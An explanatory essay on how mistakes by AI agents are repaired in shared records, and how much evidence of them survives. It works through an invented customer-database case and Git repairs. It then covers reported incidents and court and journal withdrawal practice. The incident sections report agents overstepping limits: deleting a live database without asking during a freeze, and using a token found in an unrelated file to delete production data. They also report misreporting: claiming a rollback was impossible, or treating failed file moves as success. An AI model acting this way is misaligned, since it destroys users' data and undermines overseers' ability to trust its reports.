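# Erasing or preserving the traces of AI agents' mistakes in shared records

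## What does an AI agent's mistake leave behind in a shared record?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like edit files, query databases or fill in forms, working over many steps with little human input. Much of that work ends up in shared records, which are stores of information that several people or programs rely on, such as a customer database, a code repository, a wiki or a court docket. Some of what agents write there is wrong. Whoever repairs the damage has to restore the right content and decide, often without noticing, what to do with the evidence of the mistake.

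Code repositories give the best idea of how much agents now write. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects begun after August 2025 on GitHub, a site that hosts shared code. It conservatively estimated that 72% showed traces of coding agents, compared with 26% of older projects. The share is lower for individual changes. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, with data up to November 2026, found a public sign of an agent on 21% of 1,805 recent pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Both figures are probably too low, since an agent can work without leaving a recognisable mark.

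The agent failures that make the news tend to be deletions. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how a Replit agent deleted the live database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a change freeze, then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered a report that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. People notice an empty database quickly, but a wrong entry that looks right is more instructive because it can sit for an hour or a year while others build on it.

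### Forty customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from its customer database. At 10:00 the agent merges 40 records into 20, pairing different customers who share a name. One pair is Joan Meyer of Leeds and Joan Meyer of Hull. At 10:20 a colleague in sales opens their merged record and emails the Hull customer a renewal quote that includes the Leeds customer's address and recent orders. He adds a note to the record that he has sent the quote. At 11:00 an engineer finds the error.

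By then the mistake has left traces in several places. The most obvious is the *current version*, the one an ordinary reader sees, which now shows one Joan Meyer where there should be two. Another is the *version history*, which stores earlier versions in sequence and records who changed what and when. Histories vary in how much they keep. HubSpot's *Merge records*, the help page for a commercial customer database, explains that a merge combines the histories of both records, but that any value the merge changes is dated to the merge and loses its original date.

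An *audit log* is a separate list of who did what on a system, kept for later checking. The glossary entry *audit log* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers accesses to a system as well as operations on it. So the log might show that the colleague opened the Meyer record at 10:20 even if he changed nothing, while the version history would hold the text he read.

Neither of them explains why the agent took two women for one. To find out, the engineer needs the *transcript*, the stored text of the agent's run, which includes its instructions, its tool calls, their results and any reasoning the system recorded. (Researchers often call this a log too, a word that Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* for any record an AI system generates in use.) The instruction may have been to merge everyone with the same name, or the search tool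 may have cut off the addresses. These causes need different fixes, but the merged record looks the same either way. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), an agent's reasoning often shows its intent before its actions do. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

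Transcripts can also be short-lived. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

The mistake also leaves copies elsewhere. The quote is in the Hull customer's inbox and the colleague's sent mail. If the billing system pulled fresh customer data at 10:30, it has the merged Meyer record too. Another agent may also have read that record and stored a summary in its own memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that the vast majority of systems could not produce a definite list of the decisions a bad record had influenced, so in those systems nobody can review them afterwards.

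The last trace is an account of the incident, which exists only if somebody writes it. Engineering teams often write a *blameless postmortem*, in which they look for causes in the system and do not punish the people involved. For agents, Ezell and colleagues want an incident report to name the exact model and system version and the tools in use, and to include the relevant parts of the activity log with private details blacked out.

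### Who can still see the mistake

To *revert* is to restore earlier content by adding a new change. The mistake stays in the version history, where anyone with access can read it. Some software cannot do this. HubSpot, for example, warns users that they cannot unmerge two records. Staff can look up who merged them and when, and for merges made in one tool they can export the old values for up to 90 days, but they have to rebuild the lost record by hand. Less Annoying CRM's *Undoing a merge* describes an option to undo merges one pair at a time, and warns that bulk merges are extremely difficult and sometimes impossible to undo in bulk. Agents are quick to work in bulk, so this limit matters for them.

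A *compensating action*, such as a refund or a correction notice, offsets an action that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions that an action must meet to be undone exactly rather than compensated for. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person making the repair must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the example, 19 of the 20 pairs may well meet all three conditions. The Meyers fail the third because of the email. The company can apologise to the Leeds customer and ask the Hull customer to delete the message, but this won't make anyone forget it and will usually make more people aware of the mistake.

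*Marking as wrong* leaves the entry in place and adds a label, so every reader sees both. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, has a "deprecated" rank for statements known to include errors, and editors can attach a reason. HL7's *Definitions for the entered-in-error-status extension*, part of an international standard for medical data, notes that many erroneous records are deleted, but that in some clinical settings they must stay, marked as errors.

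*Hiding* an entry removes it from general view but still lets some authorised people read it. HL7's *Manage Record Entry Retraction* sets out how this works for patients' records. The erroneous entry no longer appears in ordinary searches, the person who retracts it gives the reason, and the entry stays in the audit records in case it is needed by a court or for another exceptional reason.

To *purge* is to destroy an entry so that nobody can read it again, which is hard to do. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that after an owner rewrites a project's history, the removed data may survive in other people's copies, in cached pages and in old pull requests. It also warns that one developer with an outdated copy can restore all of the data through a routine update. Git, the software that tracks the versions, builds cryptographic checks into the identifier of every change,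 so a person with an older copy can see that the history has changed and work out what the owner removed. A record built so that people can detect later changes is *tamper-evident*. An *append-only* record is stricter, because people may add entries but never change or delete them.

Hiding and purging can both leave a *removal notice*, a visible marker showing who removed the material, when and why. If a purge succeeds without leaving one, later readers can't tell whether someone erased a mistake or there never was one.

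### Four repairs at 11:00

Suppose the invented company's database does allow reverts and stores its version history alongside the customer data. The audit log is on a separate server and lists actions without their contents. An auditor will come in six months, by which time the transcript will have expired. The engineer has four options.

She could type the right values directly into the database, bypassing the software that records versions. She could revert the merges and move the colleague's note to the right Meyer. She could restore the backup from 9:55. Or she could correct the records and then delete every version from the hour in between and the matching lines of the audit log.

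| Repair | Leeds customer | Colleague | Engineer | Auditor, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent overwrite | Correct details; no explanation on file if she asks about the email | A record that has changed without explanation | The agent's side of it, while the transcript lasts | A merge in the log, with no sign that it was wrong or that anyone fixed it |
| Revert | Correct details, and a full answer if she asks | The merge, his own note and the repair, in order | All 40 records before and after | The same sequence, with names, times and any reason the engineer gave |
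| 9:55 backup | Correct details; no note of the email | His 10:20 note has vanished | Whatever she copied out first, plus the transcript | Log lines for a merge and a restore, with no contents behind them |
| Purged history | Correct details; the company cannot check what it sent from its own database | Nothing in the record, though the email is in his sent folder | The transcript and her memory | Nothing, or a gap if there is a removal notice |

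The Leeds customer sees correct details after any of the four corrections, but none of them recalls the email. If she hears about it and asks who has her address, the company will find a complete answer in its own records only if it used the revert.

Restoring the backup removes the bad merges, but it also removes every order, payment and note entered between 9:55 and 11:00. The danger is easy to overlook because restoring a backup looks like good practice. When Waghmare and Sufi tested the equivalent on files, restoring a full snapshot brought back the starting contents exactly, but it wiped out legitimate later work in both scenarios where someone else had since written to the file. In a small database, they found that deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row another user had added to it. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so an engineer who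 checked the repair by comparing the two states would have seen nothing wrong.

### Two acts, sometimes one command

Restoring correct content is separate from destroying the evidence of the error. A revert restores the content and keeps the evidence. Deleting lines from the audit log destroys evidence but could leave all 20 false Meyers and similar errors in place. Restoring the 9:55 backup corrects the content and destroys the evidence, even if the engineer wanted only the correction. The auditor is left with the same two log lines whether she was in a hurry or had something to hide.

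Programmers routinely treat the contents of files and their history as separate things. Git's documentation describes two ways of combining separate lines of work, merging and rebasing, which end in identical files. Merging keeps the branching history as it occurred, while rebasing replaces it with a tidier sequence. Designers of agents have begun to use the same separation. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns an agent's surroundings to an earlier checkpoint after a failure, drops the agent's notes about the state that no longer exists, and keeps the reusable lessons. The engineer can do something similar without special software by copying the versions from 10:00 to 11:00 to a safe place before she restores the backup.

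### What people want from removal, and from keeping

One reason to remove the mistake is that a salesperson who opens the Meyer record at 10:50 will trust it, and a warning in the history protects only those who look there. Privacy is the stronger reason in this example. The 10:00 version puts two strangers' addresses and orders on one page, and everyone with access to the history can read that version as long as it stays there. Wikidata lets editors keep a false statement under the deprecated rank, but they may not use that rank to keep non-public personal information.

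The Git documentation also presents a case for tidiness, though tidiness sounds trivial beside these concerns. On this view, nobody publishes the first draft of a book, and a history full of false starts is hard to follow. The same chapter gives the opposing view that the history records what happened and that changing it amounts to lying. It suggests a compromise, which is to clean up work that has never left one's own machine and leave alone anything that other people may have built on. By that test, the Meyer merge could be tidied away until 10:20 at the latest.

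Other people need a record of the mistake. Some have to decide whether the agent may run unattended next month, and if engineers fix its errors silently, an agent that makes ten a week looks the same as one that makes none. Anyone who wants to prevent the next bad merge needs to know what caused this one. The Leeds customer has a claim that somebody answer for what happened to her data, which takes more than storing it correctly from now on.

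Keeping records does not by itself satisfy that claim. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, treat a log as possible evidence in a procedure where somebody must answer to somebody else, not as the procedure itself. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, 37 clearly described some trace of the agent's actions, 2 clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and 1 clearly described a way for an affected person to challenge it. A single coder made these judgements, and companies may have controls they do not publish, so the counts measure only what outsiders can learn.

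Shi and DiFranzo also warn against storing everything, since detailed logs expose employees' actions, passwords and private content to people who don't need to see them. They would give each party a view limited to what it needs, and link all the views through one identifier for the action. The engineer would see the detailed run. The Leeds customer would see the action that involved her, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it put right. This would ease a good part of the conflict, because much of the objection to keeping the 10:00 version is about who can read it. It would not help with data so sensitive that no one should hold it. It also leaves open who should keep the full copy when the obvious choice is the company whose agent made the mistake.

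## How is an agent's mistake undone, and what evidence survives the repair?

Every way of undoing a mistake relies on something prepared before it happened, such as an old value, a full copy of the data or a plan for a second action that offsets the first. That preparation limits what a repair can restore. It also largely determines what an auditor can learn afterwards, because several methods restore the content by replacing the state that contains the error.

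### Before a change is final

Databases offer the cleanest way to undo a mistake. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database applies either together or not at all. Until a program *commits* the transaction, which makes the changes permanent, a *rollback* command restores the old values, and other users normally can't see the new ones. If the agent in the earlier example had put its 20 merges in one transaction, and a check had caught the two Joan Meyers before the commit, a rollback would have undone the merges before any salesperson could open the merged record. Only the transcript, or a log outside the customer tables, would show that the agent had tried.

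This kind of rollback works only before a change is committed, and an agent's tools may commit immediately. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents write to a SQLite database. The tool committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. They had more success saving the old value beforehand and restoring it only if nobody else had changed that row in the meantime. This worked even when another user had edited a different row. If another user had edited the same row, the command left the newer value in place, and a person would have to decide which value was right.

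### Going back to a saved copy

A *snapshot* is a full copy of a set of data at one moment. It has to be made before the mistake and stored where the mistake cannot affect it. Restoring it returns everything to that moment, so, as with the 9:55 backup, any good work people have done since is lost. To avoid this loss, Waghmare and Sufi tried two more careful procedures on files. One restores the old copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The other, a *three-way merge*, compares the old copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's edit. When a colleague had edited a separate paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four test files. When the colleague had edited the same line, both procedures stopped and left the file unchanged. The merge also helps investigators because it requires a saved copy of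 the agent's version, which preserves a record of the mistake.

A plain restore usually discards the evidence of the mistake. Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an agent, keeps a continuous history of each app's live database, by default for seven days, and users with editing rights can return to any second in that period. The restore replaces the live data, and users can then go further back but not forward again, so anyone who wants to study the faulty state needs to copy it first. For many databases, Replit offers a read-only view of earlier moments that lets users do this. Restoring one of its separate daily backups doesn't delete the replaced data, but users need help from Replit's support staff to get it back.

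Coding agents can also have *session checkpoints*, which save the agent's working session together with the files. An older Replit help page lists a checkpoint's contents as the project's files and settings, its database, the conversation with the agent and the agent's memory of the project. According to that page, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, but according to the current page, a rollback includes the development database and never changes live data.

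Returning the files and the conversation to the same point helps a user who wants to keep working, because the agent stops referring to code that no longer exists, but it also rolls back the conversation that might explain the mistake, which makes an investigator's work harder. The older page describes a way to roll forward to a later checkpoint. But once the user makes new changes, the later checkpoints become an alternative branch of the history, and an investigator would have to know to look there.

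### When the action has already reached other people

Compensating actions come from a database problem of the 1980s. Long transactions hold on to parts of the database, which delays shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*, so that other transactions can run in between. If a saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the part already completed.

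Suppose an agent arranging a trip buys a flight and reserves a hotel room, then finds that the conference is full. It cancels the room and asks for a refund on the flight. This works only if someone has defined a compensating step for every step and the system records which steps it has completed. The traveller ends up roughly where she started, minus a cancellation fee, but the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. The evidence survives the repair because the reservation and the cancellation both stay on file.

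Some compensations leave unplanned traces. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic row numbers in SQLite and then deleted it, SQLite kept an empty internal table for the numbering. They count such a repair as compensation because the database differs slightly from its original state.

Messages, payments and copied data need compensation because a rollback works only where one system controls every copy of what it changes. A sent email sits on somebody else's server, and as Vanlightly observes, a recipient who has read it cannot unread it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore always class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A payment changes the books of at least two parties, and the payer cannot edit the payee's books. A refund is therefore a second payment, which the payee must agree to or be forced to make,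 and both entries stay on the statements. The owner of copied data often does not know how many copies exist. She can ask people to delete theirs, but she cannot check that they have.

Rolling back only the sender's side can add a new error. If an engineer returns an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

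### One bad commit in Git

Version control needs the least preparation, because it saves each version as people work. In Git, a saved change is called a *commit*. A project might have three commits, A, B and C. In B, an agent mistakenly removed a check that stops the company from sending the same invoice twice. C is a colleague's good work on another part of the program.

A revert adds a fourth commit, D, which applies B's changes in reverse. The files then contain both the restored check and the colleague's work. The history is now A, B, C, D, and anyone with access can open B to see what the agent did. If C had changed the same lines as B, Git would report a conflict for a person to resolve.

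A *reset* moves the branch back to an earlier commit. Resetting to A removes both B and C from the branch, so the engineer has to reapply the colleague's work from C. This creates a new commit, C′, with a new identifier, because Git computes each identifier partly from the commit before it. A shared server normally rejects a history that drops commits it already holds, so the engineer has to publish this one with a *forced push*, which replaces the server's version with hers.

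| Repair | Published history | B's error in the files | C's work in the files | Where B can still be found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert B | A, B, C, D | No | Yes | In the history, by every reader |
| Reset by one commit, forced push | A, B | Yes | No | In the history, by every reader |
| Reset to A, forced push | A | No | No | In leftover copies |
| Reset to A, reapply C, forced push | A, C′ | No | Yes | In leftover copies |

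The second row describes what an automatic "undo the last commit" does if somebody else has committed since. Waghmare and Sufi tested the undo command listed for a Git commit tool in their list of tools. Both times they ran it after a colleague had added a later commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on the disk. When they added a check that the newest commit was still the agent's, the procedure did not undo anything.

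The leftover copies in the last two rows can last a while. Git keeps a *reflog*, a private list of the commits the branch used to point to, on the machine where the engineer ran the reset. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for abandoned commits for 30 days, after which its clean-up can delete the commits themselves. Colleagues who downloaded the project earlier also still have B. But if an agent ran the reset in a temporary workspace, the reflog disappears when the workspace does. Somebody who sees only A and C′ on the server has no reason to look for B.

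### How often an undo exists

In a study dated 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tried to find out which of an agent's actions can be undone. They listed 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. With AI assistance, they sorted the tools into five classes by the effect of their actions: no effect, exactly restorable, compensable, hard to recover from, and irreversible. Most of the tools (333) only read information. In the draft labels, 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only 31 allow exact restoration.

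The labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft label for 75 (51%), was more pessimistic for 67, and was more optimistic for 6. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, and he agreed on only one. The 51% is not an accuracy rate, because Sufi is a coauthor who approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, and some of the disagreement was about how to count the chance that an outsider had noticed the change. Still, the same small team's two passes differed so much on the class that matters most for undoing mistakes that there is good reason to test an undo before relying on it.

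Their browser experiment shows that you can't reliably judge from a tool's name whether its action can be undone. The researchers typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a rich-text editor that didn't save drafts, the text was lost in all three browsers. When the page had saved every edit in the browser's local storage, all three recovered the whole draft. The agent's action is "close tab" each time, and whether anyone can undo it depends on what the page saved beforehand.

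Researchers have paid little attention to building such mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback "the rarest capability" and found that the 435 works it examined paid more attention to storing and retrieving an agent's records than to governing or recovering them. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, and it covers research, while companies such as Replit already sell several kinds of rollback. It also sets a demanding standard for recovery, which must address the decisions that rested on a bad record as well as the record itself.

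An agent may also be wrong about whether its mistake is reversible. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When a listing showed that the old folder was empty, the agent took this as proof of success. When the user asked it to put the files back, it looked for them in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to run on systems outside the agent, because the same false belief that caused the damage will also misdirect the repair.

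### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the Replit user mentioned earlier, runs SaaStr, a community for people who found software companies. He had spent nine days building an app with the agent when, without asking, it ran a database update command that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin dated the deletion to 17 July in posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). According to SaaStr's own account, the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent also could not consult Replit's documentation on backups, according to the same account. That may be why it gave him the wrong advice about a rollback.

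The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post that the rollback worked after all. According to Replit's documentation at the time, which The Stack quoted, a rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits, database changes and the context of the conversation with the agent. The rollback that recovered the records could therefore have removed the agent's account of what happened from the project, but the published reports do not establish whether it did.

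The evidence that certainly survived is the screenshots of the agent's admissions that Lemkin posted on X, where no rollback could reach them. But Lemkin chose what to post. As The Stack noted, he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and without those it is hard to tell how the agent came to run the command. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback systems.

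### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Grigorev, who founded the free online course provider DataTalks.Club, describes his own case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February, he was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers from a written description. Terraform relies on a *state file* that lists what it has already built. Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform treated the whole course platform as missing and started to build a second one. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

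While it did so, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then ran the Terraform command that destroys everything listed in the state file, which now listed the real platform. The command deleted the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with all the database's automatic snapshots.

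Grigorev saw in Amazon's event log that the system had made a backup at 2 a.m., but the link did not lead to it. He paid for a higher level of support, and the support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reported that he recovered the data with Amazon's help.

The recovery seems to have overwritten nothing of value. Grigorev built a new database from the snapshot and deleted only an empty one he had created while waiting. If Amazon restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, the new database would lack anything students submitted in the following 21 hours, though he mentions no such gap. The lost evidence was the newer state file, which listed resources from the failed first attempt. The agent overwrote that file before the original database was deleted.

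His two accounts also show why a transcript is worth keeping. In the original post, he quotes the agent proposing the destroy command as cleaner and simpler. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says it complained that deleting things one by one is boring. The difference is harmless here because he accepts the blame in both accounts, but it would matter in a dispute over who had approved what.

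### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for their reservations. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. This erased the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

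Crane, the founder, restored the newest backup he could reach, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe's card payment records and from calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing newer customers who had no account in the restored database. The payments and messages, which a rollback could not undo, had become the best evidence of what the database used to contain.

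Crane announced on 27 April that the original data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's explanation, as given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Yet more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway's staff still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

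The deletion request survives because Crane and Abdelwahab both published it, and so does the explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked for one. Abdelwahab does not explain what happened to the weekend's work. By Monday PocketOS had one database with three-month-old data plus whatever the firms had re-entered, and a recovered one that was complete up to Friday. If it switched to the recovered one, the weekend's entries would be missing. If it combined the two, a booking rebuilt from an email could appear alongside the original.

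In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the agent's reply or the screen first led the person who lost the data to believe that no usable recent copy was left, and each time this was wrong. Three well-publicised recoveries can't show how often such copies exist, but they suggest asking the provider before rebuilding anything in place of the lost data. They also mean that a copy may survive when someone deletes a record to get rid of it.

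Since the agent's deletion, Railway has made volumes deleted by a program recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Volumes that a person deleted from the dashboard were already recoverable for that long. Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to notice a missing database, which Crane reported to Railway within ten minutes. It would do little for the two Joan Meyers if nobody opened their record until the following month. By then, Replit's default seven days would also have run out, and Git's reflog would be about to expire. Whoever found the wrong entry might no longer have the old values needed to correct it.

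## What happens when courts and journals withdraw a faulty document?

A repair can destroy the evidence of a mistake, but it can also leave the wrong text where people will find it and go on relying on it. This second danger is the main argument for removing mistakes from a record altogether. Courts and academic journals faced this problem long before AI, and their practices differ enough to test the argument. In two American cases from 2025, judges took down rulings that contained AI-generated errors. Journals usually leave a withdrawn paper online with a warning, and researchers have counted how often later authors heed the warning.

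In both court cases, a member of the judge's staff used an AI tool, not an agent, to help research or draft a ruling, and people then filed the result. Each judge still faced the same decision as an engineer with a bad merge, because other people were already reading the document.

### Two rulings withdrawn on one day

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July about errors in the ruling. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the ruling misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited. It also attributed to the defendants two statements that, according to their lawyers, nobody had accused them of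 making.

Neals had the ruling removed the next day. That October, Neals (2025) wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy, and that the court had released an early draft before the usual checks.

The court replaced the June ruling on the docket with a removal notice that reads only "See Text Order", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In that text order, dated 23 July, Neals said that the ruling had been "entered in error" and that another would follow. The new ruling, issued on 19 August, reached the same result.

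In the new ruling, Neals (2025) acknowledged in a footnote on page 10 of 60 that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and then withdrawn it. Grassley complained that the new ruling did not mention the old one. If a senator's office can miss that footnote while writing a letter about the withdrawal, so can a litigant without a lawyer. Grassley was right, however, that the new ruling did not identify the errors.

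Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, also withdrew a ruling on 23 July. The ruling, issued three days earlier, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*, the state's lawyers objected that the order referred to parties and allegations that were not in the lawsuit, nonexistent declarations by four people, and wording that was not in the state law. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents. His chambers, too, had filed an early draft by mistake.

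Wingate immediately replaced the order with a corrected one. He also issued a short text order granting the state's request for a correction, and his staff changed the docket entry for 20 July to show that a new order had replaced the original. But the state's lawyers noticed that the new order was stamped as filed on 20 July, although Wingate had signed it on 22 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's press release *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the replacement as "backdated".

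The stamp may have an innocent explanation. If a clerk attached the new order to the existing docket entry, the stamp might show the date of that entry. Wingate confirmed in his letter that his staff had updated the entry, but he did not mention the stamp.

Whatever its cause, the wrong date could lead anyone who opens the order without studying the docket to conclude that the corrected text had been in force since 20 July. If a newspaper had accurately quoted the original on 21 July, its reporter would now appear to have invented the quotation. Neals's replacement avoids this problem because it carries its true date and the old docket entries point to the order that explains the gap.

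### The case for taking them down, and the objections

Both judges gave much the same reason for removal. They did not want anyone, especially people representing themselves, to think they could cite a flawed draft in a future case. Wingate added that leaving his draft on the record would be confusing.

The worry was reasonable, because even though Neals's ruling was public for just over three weeks, lawyers in another securities case against a drug company had already cited it to support their own argument. After the opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers who had cited the ruling said they would withdraw the citation.

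Mississippi's lawyers cited the same concern about confusion but wanted the opposite remedy. On 28 July they asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket alongside the new one. They argued that press reports had already repeated the mistakes and that the resulting confusion would be hard to clear up without the original. They also said that the errors were too serious to be clerical and that the public deserved an explanation.

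Wingate refused the request and called the mistakes "clerical", according to a Mississippi Free Press report republished by Insurance Journal. In October he explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to check certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. Readers need to see the original order to judge whether that fairly describes four non-existent declarations.

Grassley asked both judges to restore the originals, to preserve what he called a transparent history of the courts' actions. He also pointed out that judges had been fining lawyers and removing them from cases over similar errors. Wingate told the courts' administrative office that he would not restore his order. Neals repeated his reasons for removing his and gave no sign that he would restore it.

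The judges removed the rulings from view but did not purge them. Both said that the clerk's office keeps a copy under the courts' retention rules. Copies also remain elsewhere on the two dockets. CorMedix's lawyers had attached the June ruling to their letter of complaint, and Wingate noted that his original order was an exhibit to a motion. A determined reader can still compare the old and new texts. In the CorMedix case, at least, the judge had no part in preserving the docket copy, which is there because the lawyers filed it.

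The dockets also left out how the errors arose. Neither judge publicly confirmed the use of AI until October, after Grassley had written to them. The judges described the lapse in review and their new checks in their letters, but neither mentioned whether anyone had kept the ChatGPT or Perplexity sessions, which are the nearest equivalent here to an agent's transcript. Without those sessions, an outsider can't tell whether the tool invented a quotation or a person garbled a real one.

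I would have expected the judges to explain why a large "WITHDRAWN" on every page would not have protected readers just as well.

 Wingate did note that the courts had no policy on how to mark a corrected opinion. Academic publishing does have one.

### How journals mark a withdrawn paper

A journal *retracts* a paper when its findings turn out to be unreliable, whether through fraud or honest error. According to the *Retraction guidelines* (updated September 2025) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. The paper normally stays online, and JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, a guide for journals, gives transparency as the reason.

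COPE's guidelines refer editors to the National Information Standards Organization (NISO) for details on marking retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends that the publisher put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that uses the word "retracted" in another sense. The publisher should also add a watermark and the retraction date to the PDF. The paper and a separate, free-to-read notice should link to each other, and the notice should give the reason for the retraction where possible. Databases should receive the new status in machine-readable form.

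Full removal is rare. NISO's examples of grounds for removal include a court order, a risk to someone's privacy or legal rights, a danger to public health, and publication without the necessary licences. Even then, the title, the authors' names and other identifying details stay up, and the notice should explain why the text was removed. By these standards, a ruling with false quotations would stay readable under a warning, while one that exposed a witness's medical records might be removed.

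Marking a paper also lets an editor act before she is certain. If an investigation will take months, COPE advises publishing an *expression of concern*, a notice that warns readers about possible problems. The editor can withdraw the notice if the paper turns out to be sound. Taking the paper down on suspicion would deprive readers of it during the investigation, even if it was sound.

Journals are much slower than the two judges, who acted within a day or so of the complaints. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that journals resolve most cases within 25 weeks of learning of a concern. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has identified many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that even after a journal decides to retract a paper, publishing the notice can take many months. During that time, the paper remains available without a warning to readers.

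### How often later authors acknowledge a retraction

The largest count comes from Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*. They took 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and searched a collection of freely available articles for sentences that cited them. They counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction, to give citing authors time to learn of it. Of these 13,252 sentences, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The rest cited the paper much as authors had before it was retracted.

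Hsiao and Schneider also collected results from earlier studies, and the range is wide:

| Retracted work | Later citations that acknowledged the retraction |
|---|---|
| 82 papers from medical journals | 5 of 178 (2.8%) |
| Papers indexed in PubMed (Hsiao and Schneider) | 722 of 13,252 (5.4%) |
| 46 psychology papers | 21 of 131 (16.0%) |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, cited 2005–2010 | 123 of 322 (38.2%) |
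| The same paper, cited 2011–2018 | 360 of 502 (71.7%) |

The studies used different counting methods, so small differences between their results mean little. The large differences probably reflect publicity. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism became notorious and got far more attention than nearly all other retracted papers. The journal retracted part of it in 2004 and all of it in 2010. After the full retraction, most authors who cited it mentioned that it had been retracted.

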